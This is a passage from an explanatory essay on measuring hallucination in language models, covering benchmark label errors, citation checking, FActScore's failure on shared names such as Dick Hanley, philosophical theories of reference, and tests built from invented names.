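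None of these steps checks whether the source is right. If the search returns the one-sentence article that misled Luke, the claim that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete counts as supported even though it is false.

A test may also make the opposite error and count a true claim as false because its records don't mention it. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models extract facts from documents whose facts annotators had already listed. The benchmark treats the list as complete, so an extracted fact that isn't on it counts as wrong. Two other models reviewed samples of these "wrong" facts and judged that the documents supported 20.5 percent of those from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and 15.8 percent of those from GPT-4.1. If those judgments are right, the share of extracted facts that are correct rises from 42 to 54 percent for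 Qwen and from 31 to 42 percent for GPT-4.1.

No person checked these reviews, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the annotators' list was already a second version, which other researchers had made because the first left out too many facts. The reviewing models also flagged identity mistakes in the records. When the program and the stored label linked a name to different Wikipedia entries, the models marked the label as wrong in nearly two-thirds of the sampled cases.

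### Wrong labels and ambiguous cases

Researchers test graders on benchmarks in which people have already labeled whether a document supports each statement. A grader loses points for disagreeing with a label, even if the label is wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, combined examples from 14 such benchmarks to find out how often this happens.

They began with statements that nobody could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is. A model that saw only the statements removed about 42 percent of the examples as unverifiable or ambiguous. After the team had also removed statements that closely copied the document and balanced the two labels, 1,749 examples remained. They then separated wrong labels from ambiguous cases as follows:

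1. Four leading models judged every example and explained their verdicts. For 40 percent of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Three model judges reviewed the explanations. One looked for missing parts of the statement, another checked whether the verdict followed from the reasoning, and a third checked each step. Explanations that passed all three reviews left 344 examples.
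3. Two of the researchers examined each of these. If both found the model's reasoning correct and saw nothing debatable, they counted the label as wrong. If both found the reasoning incorrect and saw nothing debatable, they counted it as the model's error. They classified the rest as ambiguous.

The team found 117 wrong labels (6.7 percent of the 1,749 examples) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1 percent). The model was clearly at fault in only 68 of the 344 examples. The judgments were difficult. In the first round, the two researchers agreed on only 52.4 percent of the examples, and the team rechecked 171 of them to make sure the disagreements weren't slips.

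Over a third of the ambiguous cases were ambiguous because the document gave incomplete or indirect information, such as only part of a person's name. In others, the answer depended on what the reader knew. For example, one document is about "United" and the statement is about the "Red Devils". A reader who knows that both are names for Manchester United may find the statement supported, while another reader may not. About a tenth of the ambiguous cases involved numbers, such as whether "1000.3" in a document supports "1000" in a statement.

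The corrections mostly reduced the number of examples labeled "not supported", which fell from about 870 to 693. The number labeled "supported" rose slightly. The original annotators may therefore have missed some support, as they seem to have done in the documents that Lin and colleagues used.

Seo and colleagues measured the effect on graders with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, the nine graders they compared scored 8 to 13 points higher. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, rose from 73.4 to 81.2 but fell from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 and moved from third to second. On the ambiguous cases alone, with their original labels, o1 scored only 9.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5.

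The way examples were selected explains part of these results. An example could enter the ambiguous set only if a strong model's answer differed from its label, so similar models were bound to score badly there. The corrections also replaced labels with strong models' answers, which probably helped o1 more than MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models used for selection from the comparison, but the remaining models may share some of their tendencies. Nobody checked the labels that matched all four models' answers, so the real number of faulty labels is probably higher.

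Apart from MiniCheck, the graders in this comparison worked from SAFE's instructions. Seo and colleagues also tried 12 models with nine worked examples instead, and all but one improved. The best grader overall was o1 with these examples. Instructions that cover every borderline case are hard to write, and examples may show a grader how to judge such cases.

### Conversations with required citations

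Fan and colleagues, like Bang and colleagues, define hallucination by what the model had access to. They find it hard to check a statement against training data, so HalluHard requires models to cite sources. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but its questions were meant to have answers that don't change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination.

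Each conversation has an opening question and two follow-ups. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions each from law, research and medicine, and had the grader check up to five claims per reply, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per field. For programming, they used all 200 questions and judged each reply as a whole, failing it if it contained an invented package, import or function. Checking each function call separately would wrongly flag some functions as invented, because a web search can't find a function that the model defined earlier in the same reply.

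The table shows the hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. They published the results in February 2026.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
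| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

The average is hard to interpret because it combines a percentage of claims in three fields with a percentage of replies in the fourth. Search greatly reduced the rate in research and medicine, but with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Claude did slightly worse in programming.

The 84 percent rate for Claude's research answers measures how often the cited sources failed to support its claims, not how often the claims were false. A model without search has to cite from memory, so it can fail on a true claim by citing a paper that doesn't contain it. It can also pass when it accurately reports a mistake in a paper. The rate matters to a lawyer or a doctor who intends to rely on the citations.

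Fan and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure separately on research questions. With search, the share of Claude's claims with a wrong reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent, and the share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. For GPT-5.2, wrong references fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent. Search therefore eliminated most of GPT-5.2's wrong references but left about half of its claims unsupported by their sources. Fan and colleagues note that the models can't open the PDFs they find, and that GPT-5.2 cites more research papers while Claude cites more encyclopedic sources. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from citing pages it can read.

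In the fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared later, because the model's earlier replies are part of the input it continues from. In programming the rate fell, apparently because follow-up questions were narrower than the opening request. More reasoning also had mixed effects. In law, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4 percent without reasoning, 28.8 percent at the low setting, 33.5 percent at the medium setting and 25.7 percent at the highest. Claude's rate hardly changed.

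The choice of questions greatly affects such figures. On the prompts of LongFact and FActScore, which mostly concern well-documented subjects, a chart from OpenAI shows rates of 0.6 to 5.7 percent for five of its 2025 models with browsing. A second OpenAI chart shows rates of 0.8 to 37.7 percent for seven models without browsing. Fan and colleagues put the best GPT-5 results on LongFact without browsing at about 1 percent, whereas GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 64.8 percent on HalluHard without search. Both figures can be accurate because HalluHard covers more obscure subjects and requires citations.

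### A supplied document as the only standard

FACTS Grounding requires no search because the prompt already contains the document. Graders can't retrieve a page about the wrong Peano, and they all see the same evidence every time the test runs. It is also reasonable to count a claim against the model if the document doesn't mention it, because the user asked for an answer from that text alone. In HalluHard, by contrast, the model chooses the document by citing it, and the grader has to find it.

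The test measures only faithfulness, but it isn't easy. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 scored 69.6 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1 percent. Giving a model the right text is therefore not enough to keep its answer faithful to that text. All three models scored higher on FACTS Search, where they could search the web, with 77.7, 83.8 and 73.2 percent. Because the two tests set different tasks, the higher scores don't show that models use web pages better than supplied documents.

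### Why an open record is worth having

An advantage of source-based checking is that other people can see the evidence and correct a wrong verdict. OpenAI's technical report on its GPT-6 Astra model included results from an internal hallucination benchmark. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two AI researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the report provided "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The benchmark may be excellent, but outsiders can't check its verdicts or correct any that are wrong.

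An open record has let people find and fix such mistakes. Seo and colleagues could correct 117 labels because each example came with the document that the original annotators had used. Dixit and Pandey could trace errors to retrieval because their system keeps the search separate from the judgment. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a plan to test leading models in the same open way, with a public benchmark that outsiders can audit.

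Openly recording a source doesn't make it reliable, but it turns a general argument about whether a model is reliable into a narrow one about a particular page, which people can often settle. If two graders disagree about "Peano taught in Bologna", they can compare the passages they used. If one grader used a page about a piano teacher instead of the mathematician, that grader will probably concede.

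Checking claims this way requires being able to open the sources. Fan and colleagues had to leave Gemini with web search out of HalluHard because their grader couldn't open the links Gemini returned. A live search may also return different pages next year, so a test that anyone can repeat exactly has to store the passages along with the verdicts. Its maintainers can then correct the verdict on Peano, find every other verdict that relied on the same page, and recalculate the score.

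## Names with more than one bearer

Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta, once wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in December 1970. The model had received passages from Wikipedia and joined the start of the swimmer's life to the end of the coach's. Each claim in the biography has support on one of the two pages, so its FActScore, the share of claims that a source supports, is 100 percent. Chiang and Lee use the biography as their main example of a false text whose claims are all supported.

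### One bearer for all the claims

A biography gets 100 percent on FActScore if it meets the first of these conditions, but a reader expects it to meet the second:

- For every claim *a*, there is a bearer *e* of the name such that the page on *e* supports *a*.
- There is a bearer *e* of the name such that, for every claim *a*, the page on *e* supports *a*.

The conditions differ only in the order of "every" and "there is". For example, everyone in a town can have a doctor without everyone having the same doctor. If a name has only one bearer, the two conditions are equivalent, and FActScore's fault does no harm. If there are two Hanleys, the text can meet the first condition and fail the second.

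Chiang and Lee's revised measure, D-FActScore (for "Disambig-FActScore"), adds two steps between splitting a text and checking its claims:

1. Split the text into atomic claims, as before.
2. Group the claims. Two claims belong together if a reader who knows nothing else about the name might think that they concern the same individual.
3. Link each group to the bearer whose page supports the largest share of its claims.
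4. Check each claim against that bearer's page only.

For a text *y* with claims *A*, divided into groups *A*₁ to *A*ₙ that the grader has linked to bearers *e*₁ to *e*ₙ,

D-FActScore(*y*) = (claims in *A*₁ that the page on *e*₁ supports + … + claims in *A*ₙ that the page on *e*ₙ supports) ÷ number of claims in *A*.

Three of the claims in the Hanley text are that he was a swimmer, was born in 1936 and died in 1970. They form one group because the text reads as the life of one man. The swimmer's page supports two of them and the coach's page supports one, so the grader links the group to the swimmer. The score is then 2/3, whereas FActScore gives 3/3.

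The grouping depends on how the text is written, so a model can mention several people without losing points. One model wrote about Joseph F. Smith, a president of the Mormon church born in 1838, and then about Joseph F. Smith, a congressman from Pennsylvania born in 1920. A reader can tell that these are two men, so the grader checks each group against its own page. The text scores 87 percent on both measures.

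The linking rule is lenient because it always picks the bearer who gives the text the highest score. If every claim is true of at least one of two people, at least half the claims must be true of one of them, so a text that mixes their lives can't score below 50 percent. A text that makes the opposite mistake, presenting one swimmer as two, could still score 100 percent because different groups can link to the same bearer. Chiang and Lee tried requiring different bearers for different groups, but dropped this from their program because it hardly changed the results and took longer to run.

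### Mixed biographies in 2024

To find out how often models mix people up, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each have a Wikipedia page listing several bearers. Names in this collection, called AmbigBio, have 4.6 bearers on average. For each name, a search program retrieved five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and a model had to write a biography from those passages alone. The passages kept their titles, which often include a label such as "(swimmer)" that can help a model tell the bearers apart. But the instructions were to write a biography of "the person", which suggests that there is only one.

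Three freelance fact-checkers then scored 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models. Tulu 2 is an open model with 13 billion parameters, like the version of Llama 2 in the study.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Biographies a reader would see per text | Real bearers per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
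| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The two open models' scores fell by about 9 and 16 points, and ChatGPT's fell by 6. The last two columns help explain the difference. ChatGPT usually wrote about two people and made it clear that there were two. Llama 2 also drew on more than one person in many of its texts, but nearly always presented them as one person.

One text that mixed facts about three people named John Hemming scored 100 percent on FActScore and 71 percent on D-FActScore. It starts with the historian and explorer, born in 1935, then describes another Hemming's years at Clapham Grammar School and finally a third Hemming's physics degree from Oxford. The phrase "went on to study" makes the schoolboy and the explorer sound like the same person.

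FActScore also put the open models in the wrong order. Llama 2 beat Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore but lost by 4.8 on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee read the texts and found that Llama 2 was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu copied less but was better at keeping people separate. FActScore gives credit for copied sentences even when they mix up different people with the same name. This is a clearer failure than scoring every model too high by the same amount, because a developer who used FActScore to choose between these two would have picked the one that misled readers more.

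The human scores are somewhat uncertain. Two annotators read the same text in only 30 of the 300 cases. They agreed on the number of biographies in 28 of those, and on the verdict for individual claims about 74 to 85 percent of the time. An automatic version, in which GPT-3.5 did the grouping, ranked the models in the same order but found less mixing. For Llama 2, the gap between FActScore and D-FActScore was 9 points in the automatic version and 16 points with human annotators.

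Chiang and Lee used the automatic version to test five models on all 500 names. With their standard instructions, a Llama model five times larger than another scored less than one point higher. Adding examples with ambiguous names to the prompt didn't make the models more accurate. Fame had little influence on which bearer a model chose. When a model wrote about one person although the passages covered several, it chose the person with the most-viewed Wikipedia page only 45 to 55 percent of the time.

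All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones. But the fault in FActScore's arithmetic doesn't depend on the model. Any test that checks claims one at a time against a whole encyclopedia has the same fault.

### Which Hanley the text is about

D-FActScore treats the Hanley text as a partly false biography of the swimmer. This assumes that "Hanley" refers to the same man throughout. If the name referred to the swimmer in the claim about birth and to the coach in the claim about death, both claims would be true, and FActScore would be right about each of them. Names can shift like this in a conversation about two friends called Boris, where one remark may be about the first and the next about the second. But speakers normally signal such a shift, and the biography contains no signal. If it continues with "he died in 1970", "he" refers to the man just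 named, the swimmer, so the claim is false.

On Kripke's account, a name refers to whoever stands at the start of a chain of uses. Both men have such a chain, and the model's text draws on both, so the account doesn't determine which man the name refers to. Evans (1973) pointed out a related difficulty in *The Causal Theory of Names*, which is that a name can come to refer to something other than what people first gave it to.

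His example is "Madagascar". *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) gives a slightly simplified version of the story. The name originally belonged to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors and intended to use it as they did, but he came to believe that the place was an island. His readers adopted both the name and the belief. Mapmakers drew a large island off the east coast of Africa and labelled it "Madagascar", and people eventually applied the name to the real island. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive change to the sixteenth century.

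Everybody in this chain intended to keep the reference they had received, so Kripke's conditions seem to be met at every link. The name should therefore still refer to part of the mainland, and "Madagascar is an island" should be false, but it is plainly true. Evans responded with the dominant-source theory that Koch applies to models. On that theory, "Madagascar" refers to the island because most of what people now associate with the name comes from there.

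This idea gives a fairly definite answer for Dick Hanley. If most of the text's information came from the swimmer's page, "Hanley" stands for the swimmer and the claim about his death is false. If more of it came from the coach's page, the name stands for the coach and the birth date is false instead. If the two pages contributed equally, neither source is dominant, and it's hard to see how the idea could determine the name's bearer.

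D-FActScore usually reaches the same verdict as Evans, but Evans considers where the information came from, while D-FActScore's linking rule considers whom the claims fit. Suppose a model receives only the swimmer's page and garbles it so badly that most of its claims happen to be true of the coach. On Evans's view, the text is still about the swimmer and those claims are false. The linking rule would attach them to the coach and count them as true. Kripke's objection to descriptions applies here too. Such a coincidence must be rare, though, and in Chiang and Lee's set-up a grader could check the source, because the passages the model received are on record. An answer from memory has no such record, so fit may be the best evidence available.

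Michaelson keeps the chain and changes something else. He rejects the assumption that everything that fixes a name's reference must happen before someone uses it or at that moment. Other events have features that depend on what happens later. A British warship's attack on the American frigate Chesapeake in 1807 helped to bring about the War of 1812, for example, but only because of how the two countries acted afterwards. In the same way, someone can start a new naming practice by mistake, if later speakers come to use the name routinely for the new thing. Michaelson thinks that today's use of "Madagascar" probably began when the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias reached the island around 1500 and took it for the one on his map. (He simplifies here too, since Dias really called it Saint Lawrence.)

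On this view, a grader can't always tell at the time whether an unusual use of a name is an error or the beginning of a new practice. That might matter if a model's mistaken name for a town or a plant spread through the web and people adopted it. The Hanley text is still wrong, because a new practice requires something for people to talk about, and no swimmer called Dick Hanley died in 1970.

### Partial reference

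Evans's answer works when one source dominates. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) deals with words that have two candidate referents and nothing to decide between them. Field held that such a word partially refers to both. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his examples is "mass" as Newtonians used it. Later physics distinguished two quantities, and nothing in the Newtonians' usage settles which one they were talking about.

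Frost-Arnold and Beebe, in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*, explain Field's rule with a story about ants, adapted from the philosopher Joseph Camp. Fred buys an ant colony, and the owner of the shop tells him that every colony has just one big ant. At home he decides to call the big ant "Charley". In fact the colony has two big ants, A and B. To judge a sentence about Charley, replace the name first with "Ant A" and then with "Ant B":

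- The sentence is true if it is true both times.
- It is false if it is false both times.
- Otherwise it is neither.

"Charley is an ant" is therefore true, and "Charley weighs over 100 kg" is false. If only Ant A is eating, "Charley is eating" is neither true nor false.

On a different view, which goes back to Rudolf Carnap, a genuine name must pick out exactly one thing. In one version, "Charley" stands for nothing and no simple sentence about Charley has a truth-value, not even "Charley is an ant". The table compares the possible verdicts on the Hanley text, with one harmless claim added. It assumes that the swimmer contributed most of the information and that the coach was not a swimmer.

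| Claim | Any bearer will do (FActScore) | The swimmer (Evans, D-FActScore) | Partly both (Field) | Nobody (Carnap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanley worked or competed in sport. | true | true | true | neither |
| Hanley was a swimmer. | true | true | neither | neither |
| Hanley was born in 1936. | true | true | neither | neither |
| Hanley died in 1970. | true | false | neither | neither |
| Hanley was a swimmer who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. | not checked | false | false | neither |

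In the last row, the sentence is false under Field's rule although none of its parts is, which looks odd at first. It is false because it is false of both the swimmer, who did not die in 1970, and the coach, who was not born in 1936. This seems to be simply what is wrong with the biography, which describes the life of neither Hanley.

Field's rule also shows why a grader has to check the claims together as well as separately. If the grader scored only the first four claims and left out the undecided ones, the one remaining claim would be true, and the biography would again score 100 percent.

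The rule has drawbacks. Frost-Arnold and Beebe mention "Charley is Ant A", which is neither true nor false under the rule because it is true of Ant A and false of Ant B. Many people would want to call it false, since one of the two ants that Fred's name covers isn't Ant A. On Carnap's approach, "Charley is Charley" has no truth-value either, which seems worse. Another option is to count every simple sentence about Charley as false, but then "Charley is Charley" is false too.

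Frost-Arnold and Beebe also asked ordinary speakers to judge sentences with confused names. The participants treated such names as able to refer to one or more things, which counts against the idea that "Charley" refers to nothing. This is evidence about usage, and it may not persuade philosophers who care more about a simple logic. Fred's case also differs from the model's, because he made up one name for what he thought was one ant, whereas "Dick Hanley" already had two well-established uses before the model merged them.

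Mandelkern and Linzen accept that the reference of a model's words may be highly indeterminate. They reason that if a model belongs to a speech community at all, it plausibly belongs to many, because its training text comes from so many groups of people. Swimming fans and football fans, for example, use "Dick Hanley" for different men, and the model has learned from both groups. They add that people are in the same position on a smaller scale. Someone who follows both sports also has two uses of the name, though she can usually explain which man she meant.

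A test maker can fail the Hanley biography without deciding which theory is right. Evans and Field disagree about the individual claims but agree that the complete sentence is false, and a reader would also take it as false. The choice of theory matters more for the size of the penalty. Depending on the theory, the same text could lose credit for one claim out of four or have three claims go unscored.

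### Labels and identifiers

A person who knows both Hanleys presumably has separate memories of them. A database would separate them by giving each an identifier, a code that belongs to one thing only. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, point out that language models learn from text, which contains no such codes. They tried to supply the codes from outside the model. Their database, GPTKB 2.0, contains 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million people, places and other things. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced the statements from memory.

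The program starts with one name, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asks the model for facts about him. Each thing mentioned in the answers becomes the subject of a new request, and so on. Before adding a name, the program has to decide whether it already has an entry for its bearer:

1. It finds the five existing entries with the most similar names, along with a short description of each.
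2. It gives these to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, together with the statement in which the new name occurred. The model picks one of the entries, decides that none of them fits, or replies that it is unsure.
3. If none fits, GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new thing. GPT-5-mini then makes a second comparison, this time only with entries that have exactly the same name.

For example, the database already had an entry for Munich, the capital of Bavaria, when GPT-5.1 listed "Munich" among the notable works of the actor Mathieu Amalric. A city can't be an actor's work, so the 2005 film received its own code. Later requests for facts about the film include its description, because the name alone could mean the film or the city.

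Shared names are common in the finished database, where 131,990 entries share 41,275 names, or about three entries per name. For example, 309 different entries are called "Faculty of Law" and 113 are called "Terminal 1".

Hu and colleagues checked the decisions by hand, in samples of 100. When the program merged a mention into an entry with the same name, it was right 98 times. When it merged two different names, as with "München" and "Munich", it was right 91 times. All 100 pairs of entries that it had kept separate despite a shared name were different things. They also took 100 random entries, looked for duplicates among entries with similar names, and found none for 95. This search could have missed a duplicate with a very different name.

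They also ran a version that used names alone as identifiers. It listed 365 Eurozone members, compared with 30 in GPTKB 2.0. The true number is 21, and GPTKB 2.0 exceeds it because it sometimes lists a country and its government separately. In a smaller trial on ancient Babylon, the version without identifiers treated Paris, the Trojan prince, as the French capital.

The experiment by Hu and colleagues shows that a name alone is a poor identifier, and that a program which relies on names will confuse their bearers. This is weaker than the premise they start from, that models natively have no representation of entities. A language model also decided which bearer was which, and with a sentence of context and a few descriptions it nearly always separated things with the same name. The information that distinguishes the two Munichs was available to the models, although the name "Munich" alone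 did not elicit it.

Accuracy depends on the models and the subject. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) ran almost the same procedure with smaller open models on narrower topics, and only 78 percent of the merges they checked were correct. Most of the wrong merges joined related things, such as the German word for "sun god" and the Babylonian god Shamash. Their sample included only five pairs with identical names, all correctly kept separate. A more cautious setting made the merges more reliable but left more duplicates. On the topic of Babylon, it produced 1,104 entries, compared with 662 under the standard setting.

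A hallucination test that links claims to bearers involves the same tradeoff between merging too much and merging too little, and it also needs a directory of bearers. Wikipedia can serve as the directory for well-known people. But 36.8 percent of a sample of entries in GPTKB 2.0 had no counterpart in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and most of those that Hu and colleagues checked were real. When a person isn't in the directory, a grader has to work out which web pages are about the same person. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student with a LinkedIn profile and several lists of publications under the same name. The grader must match the profile to the right list before checking any claims.

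### The same name in different records

Historians meet this problem constantly, and *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) turns it into a benchmark. The benchmark covers people of the Mongol world, who appear in sources in many languages and scripts. The same ruler may have names that look nothing alike, and two different people may both appear as "Oghul Qaimish". A model receives two names from the records and must answer that they belong to the same person, that they belong to different people, or that the case is ambiguous. One version of the task gives only the names, and another adds a short summary of what a source connected with each name reports, such as dates, relatives and offices.

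In five of the test pairs, two different people had the same name. Five models judged each pair. From the names alone, they got 0 out of 25 right. With the evidence from the sources, they got 24 right and abstained once.

The zero makes the result look worse than it is, because the benchmark counts abstentions as wrong. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna and Sol, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash made no wrong decisions on the 316 pairs in the names-only test, so they must have abstained on all five of these pairs. Abstaining is sensible when the only information is two identical names. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, never abstained, so it wrongly merged all five.

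The wider results follow the same pattern. On the 108 pairs for which Chen and Zhang had suitable source evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly 4.6 percent of the time from names alone and 99.1 percent with evidence. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.0 to 88.0 percent. Both sides of each pair were well documented, so the high scores don't mean that models can sort out historical records in general.

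Chen and Zhang then removed the names and left only the evidence. Qwen3-8B scored 94.4 percent, slightly above its 88.0 percent with both names and evidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. When it had the names as well, it made 13 mistakes, each time treating two different people as the same person. It got ten of these pairs right without the names. For four of those ten, the explanation it gave when it saw the names included conflicting details, such as different dates or offices, but it still answered "same".

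Something like this may have happened with the Hanleys. Llama 2 had passages about both men, but the shared name apparently outweighed the evidence that they were different people. The larger models in the Mongol test were not misled by the name when they had good evidence, so a current model would probably do better on the Hanley task than Llama 2. Testing this directly would require repeating the AmbigBio experiment with current models.

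### Choosing a name that nobody shares

A test maker can also avoid the problem by picking a name with only one bearer. In *MonperrusBench*, the computer scientist Martin Monperrus (2026) requested a "biography of Martin Monperrus" from about 30 models and checked the answers himself. He chose his own name partly because he knows of nobody else who has it. If a model gives the wrong birth year, the error can't be a true claim about another Martin Monperrus. The grader needs no grouping or linking, and FActScore's two conditions coincide.

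Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no false claims. GPT-5.1 made two and Grok 4 made nine. Some of the mistakes still confused him with other people. One model credited him with RepairThemAll, software that his former students wrote without him. Another named the wrong supervisor for his doctorate. Even when a person's name is unique, a model can confuse them with people who work in the same field and often appear in the same documents.

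Monperrus argues that his benchmark is representative of questions about ordinary people because he isn't famous. But it may be too easy, because his name is rare. Many ordinary people share a name with someone else, often someone better known, and a model that does well on a rare name could still attribute another person's career to them. To include such people, a test maker could put a description in the prompt, as Hu and colleagues do, and ask for a biography of "Dick Hanley, the swimmer". The stored facts would then belong to one man. But users often type only a name, and the better reply might then be to ask which Dick Hanley they mean. A grader that only counts supported claims would give that reply no credit.

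## Names with no bearer

In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea recounts how a lawyer named Lee filed a brief citing *Matter of Bourguignon*, a court decision that a language model had made up. Unlike "Dick Hanley", which has two bearers, this name has none. Suppose a model writes "*Matter of Bourguignon* dates from 2014". Most graders would mark the sentence incorrect because no such decision exists. But it's not obvious that the sentence is false. If "dates from" works like "taught in", it needs a bearer as its input, and this name doesn't provide one.

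### Russell, Strawson and free logic

In "On Denoting" (1905), Bertrand Russell argued that a sentence about "the present King of France" makes several claims at once, one of which is that such a king exists. If names are descriptions, as he thought, "*Matter of Bourguignon*" might be short for "the court decision with the title *Matter of Bourguignon*", and the sentence would claim that

1. at least one decision has that title,
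2. at most one decision has it, and
3. whatever decision has it dates from 2014.

Write *B*(*x*) for "*x* is a court decision with that title" and *D*(*x*) for "*x* dates from 2014". The sentence then becomes

∃*x* (*B*(*x*) ∧ ∀*y* (*B*(*y*) → *y* = *x*) ∧ *D*(*x*)),

which means that some *x* has the title, nothing else has it, and *x* dates from 2014. The first claim is false, so the whole sentence is false. Its denial, "*Matter of Bourguignon* does not date from 2014", has two readings. It is true if it only denies that all three claims hold, but false if it means that the decision exists and dates from some other year.

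Kripke's objections to descriptions apply to Russell's treatment of names. They seem less serious for a legal citation, which works much like a description because it gives a title, a court, a year and a page where the decision should be.

Peter Strawson replied to Russell in 1950 that a speaker who uses such a sentence takes the thing's existence for granted rather than asserting it. Philosophers call what is taken for granted a presupposition. On his view, if the presupposition is false, the sentence is neither true nor false. Gottlob Frege had held a similar view, according to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025). The view is supported by the fact that denying the sentence takes the same thing for granted. A judge who knew that the decision was invented would probably reply "There is no such case" rather than "No, that's false", which suggests that the decision was made in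 a different year.

*Two Cases of Deduction with Non-referring Descriptions* (2025) turns Strawson's view into rules of inference. Strawson argues that if a sentence of this kind is true or false, the thing it describes exists. So a grader who marks the sentence about 2014 false would imply that *Matter of Bourguignon* exists.

Free logic drops classical logic's requirement that every name stand for an existing thing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010) explains. Its three forms differ in how they treat simple sentences with empty names. Negative free logic makes them all false, positive free logic allows some to be true, and neutral free logic gives them no truth-value.

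| Sentence | Russell | Negative free logic | Positive free logic | Strawson, neutral free logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Matter of Bourguignon* dates from 2014. | false | false | true or false, depending on the system | neither |
| *Matter of Bourguignon* does not date from 2014. | true or false, depending on the reading | true | the opposite of the line above | neither |
| *Matter of Bourguignon* is *Matter of Bourguignon*. | false | false | true | neither |
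| *Matter of Bourguignon* does not exist. | true | true | true | true, if the theory makes an exception for existence |

The last line matters most to a hallucination test, because a model that corrects the mistake needs to be able to say something true.

The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong went further and held that things can have properties without existing, so Pegasus has wings. On a simple version of this view, *Matter of Bourguignon* does date from 2014, because the model described it that way. A test that followed this rule would accept almost any self-consistent invention. anotherpanacea sides with Russell and adds that an invented decision can take up a court's time without existing in any sense.

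### What "incorrect" assumes

A grader who marks the sentence about 2014 "incorrect", and by that means false, agrees with Russell or with negative free logic. Test makers rarely mention this choice, but it can change a score. Suppose a model writes ten sentences about what *Matter of Bourguignon* decided. If all ten are false, the answer's FActScore is zero. If none has a truth-value and the grader leaves them out, the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, and the model isn't penalized for inventing a court decision. This is a good practical reason to count such sentences as errors, whichever theory is right.

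A grader who agrees with Strawson can still penalise the model by checking the presupposition as a separate claim. "There is a court decision called *Matter of Bourguignon*" is false on every theory a test could sensibly use. The answer then contains one error instead of ten. HalluHard's grader similarly checks whether a cited source is correct separately from whether the source supports the claim.

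A few researchers use a third label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, label "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as neither true nor false, because both places are invented. They give negative sentences about invented things the same label, although negative free logic would make those true. This looks like Strawson's view, but their definition is about what a model has learned. For a model with knowledge *K*, a statement *φ* is "neither" if

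P(*φ* | *K*) < *ζ* and P(not *φ* | *K*) < *ξ*,

where *ζ* and *ξ* are thresholds for sufficient support. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a model may never have come across Bissau in training. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" would then be "neither" for that model, although Bissau is a real city and the sentence is false.

### Asking about invented things

Some tests avoid the question of truth-value by asking about something that doesn't exist and counting any substantive answer as a failure. They need no stored answer, but they do need names that nobody uses. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, produced 62,411 of them, 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 names of events, creative works and places. They left out names of people for privacy reasons. Their program works as follows:

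1. For a new term, it joins parts of two real words and puts the result into a real term. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule", and "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".
2. For a new name, it combines a common pattern with a rarer word or phrase from the same category. This produces a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human" and an event called "Battle for Wagner".
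3. It searches for each result in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discards any that it finds. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates.

Jung and Gonen then removed some names to keep any one pattern from appearing too often.

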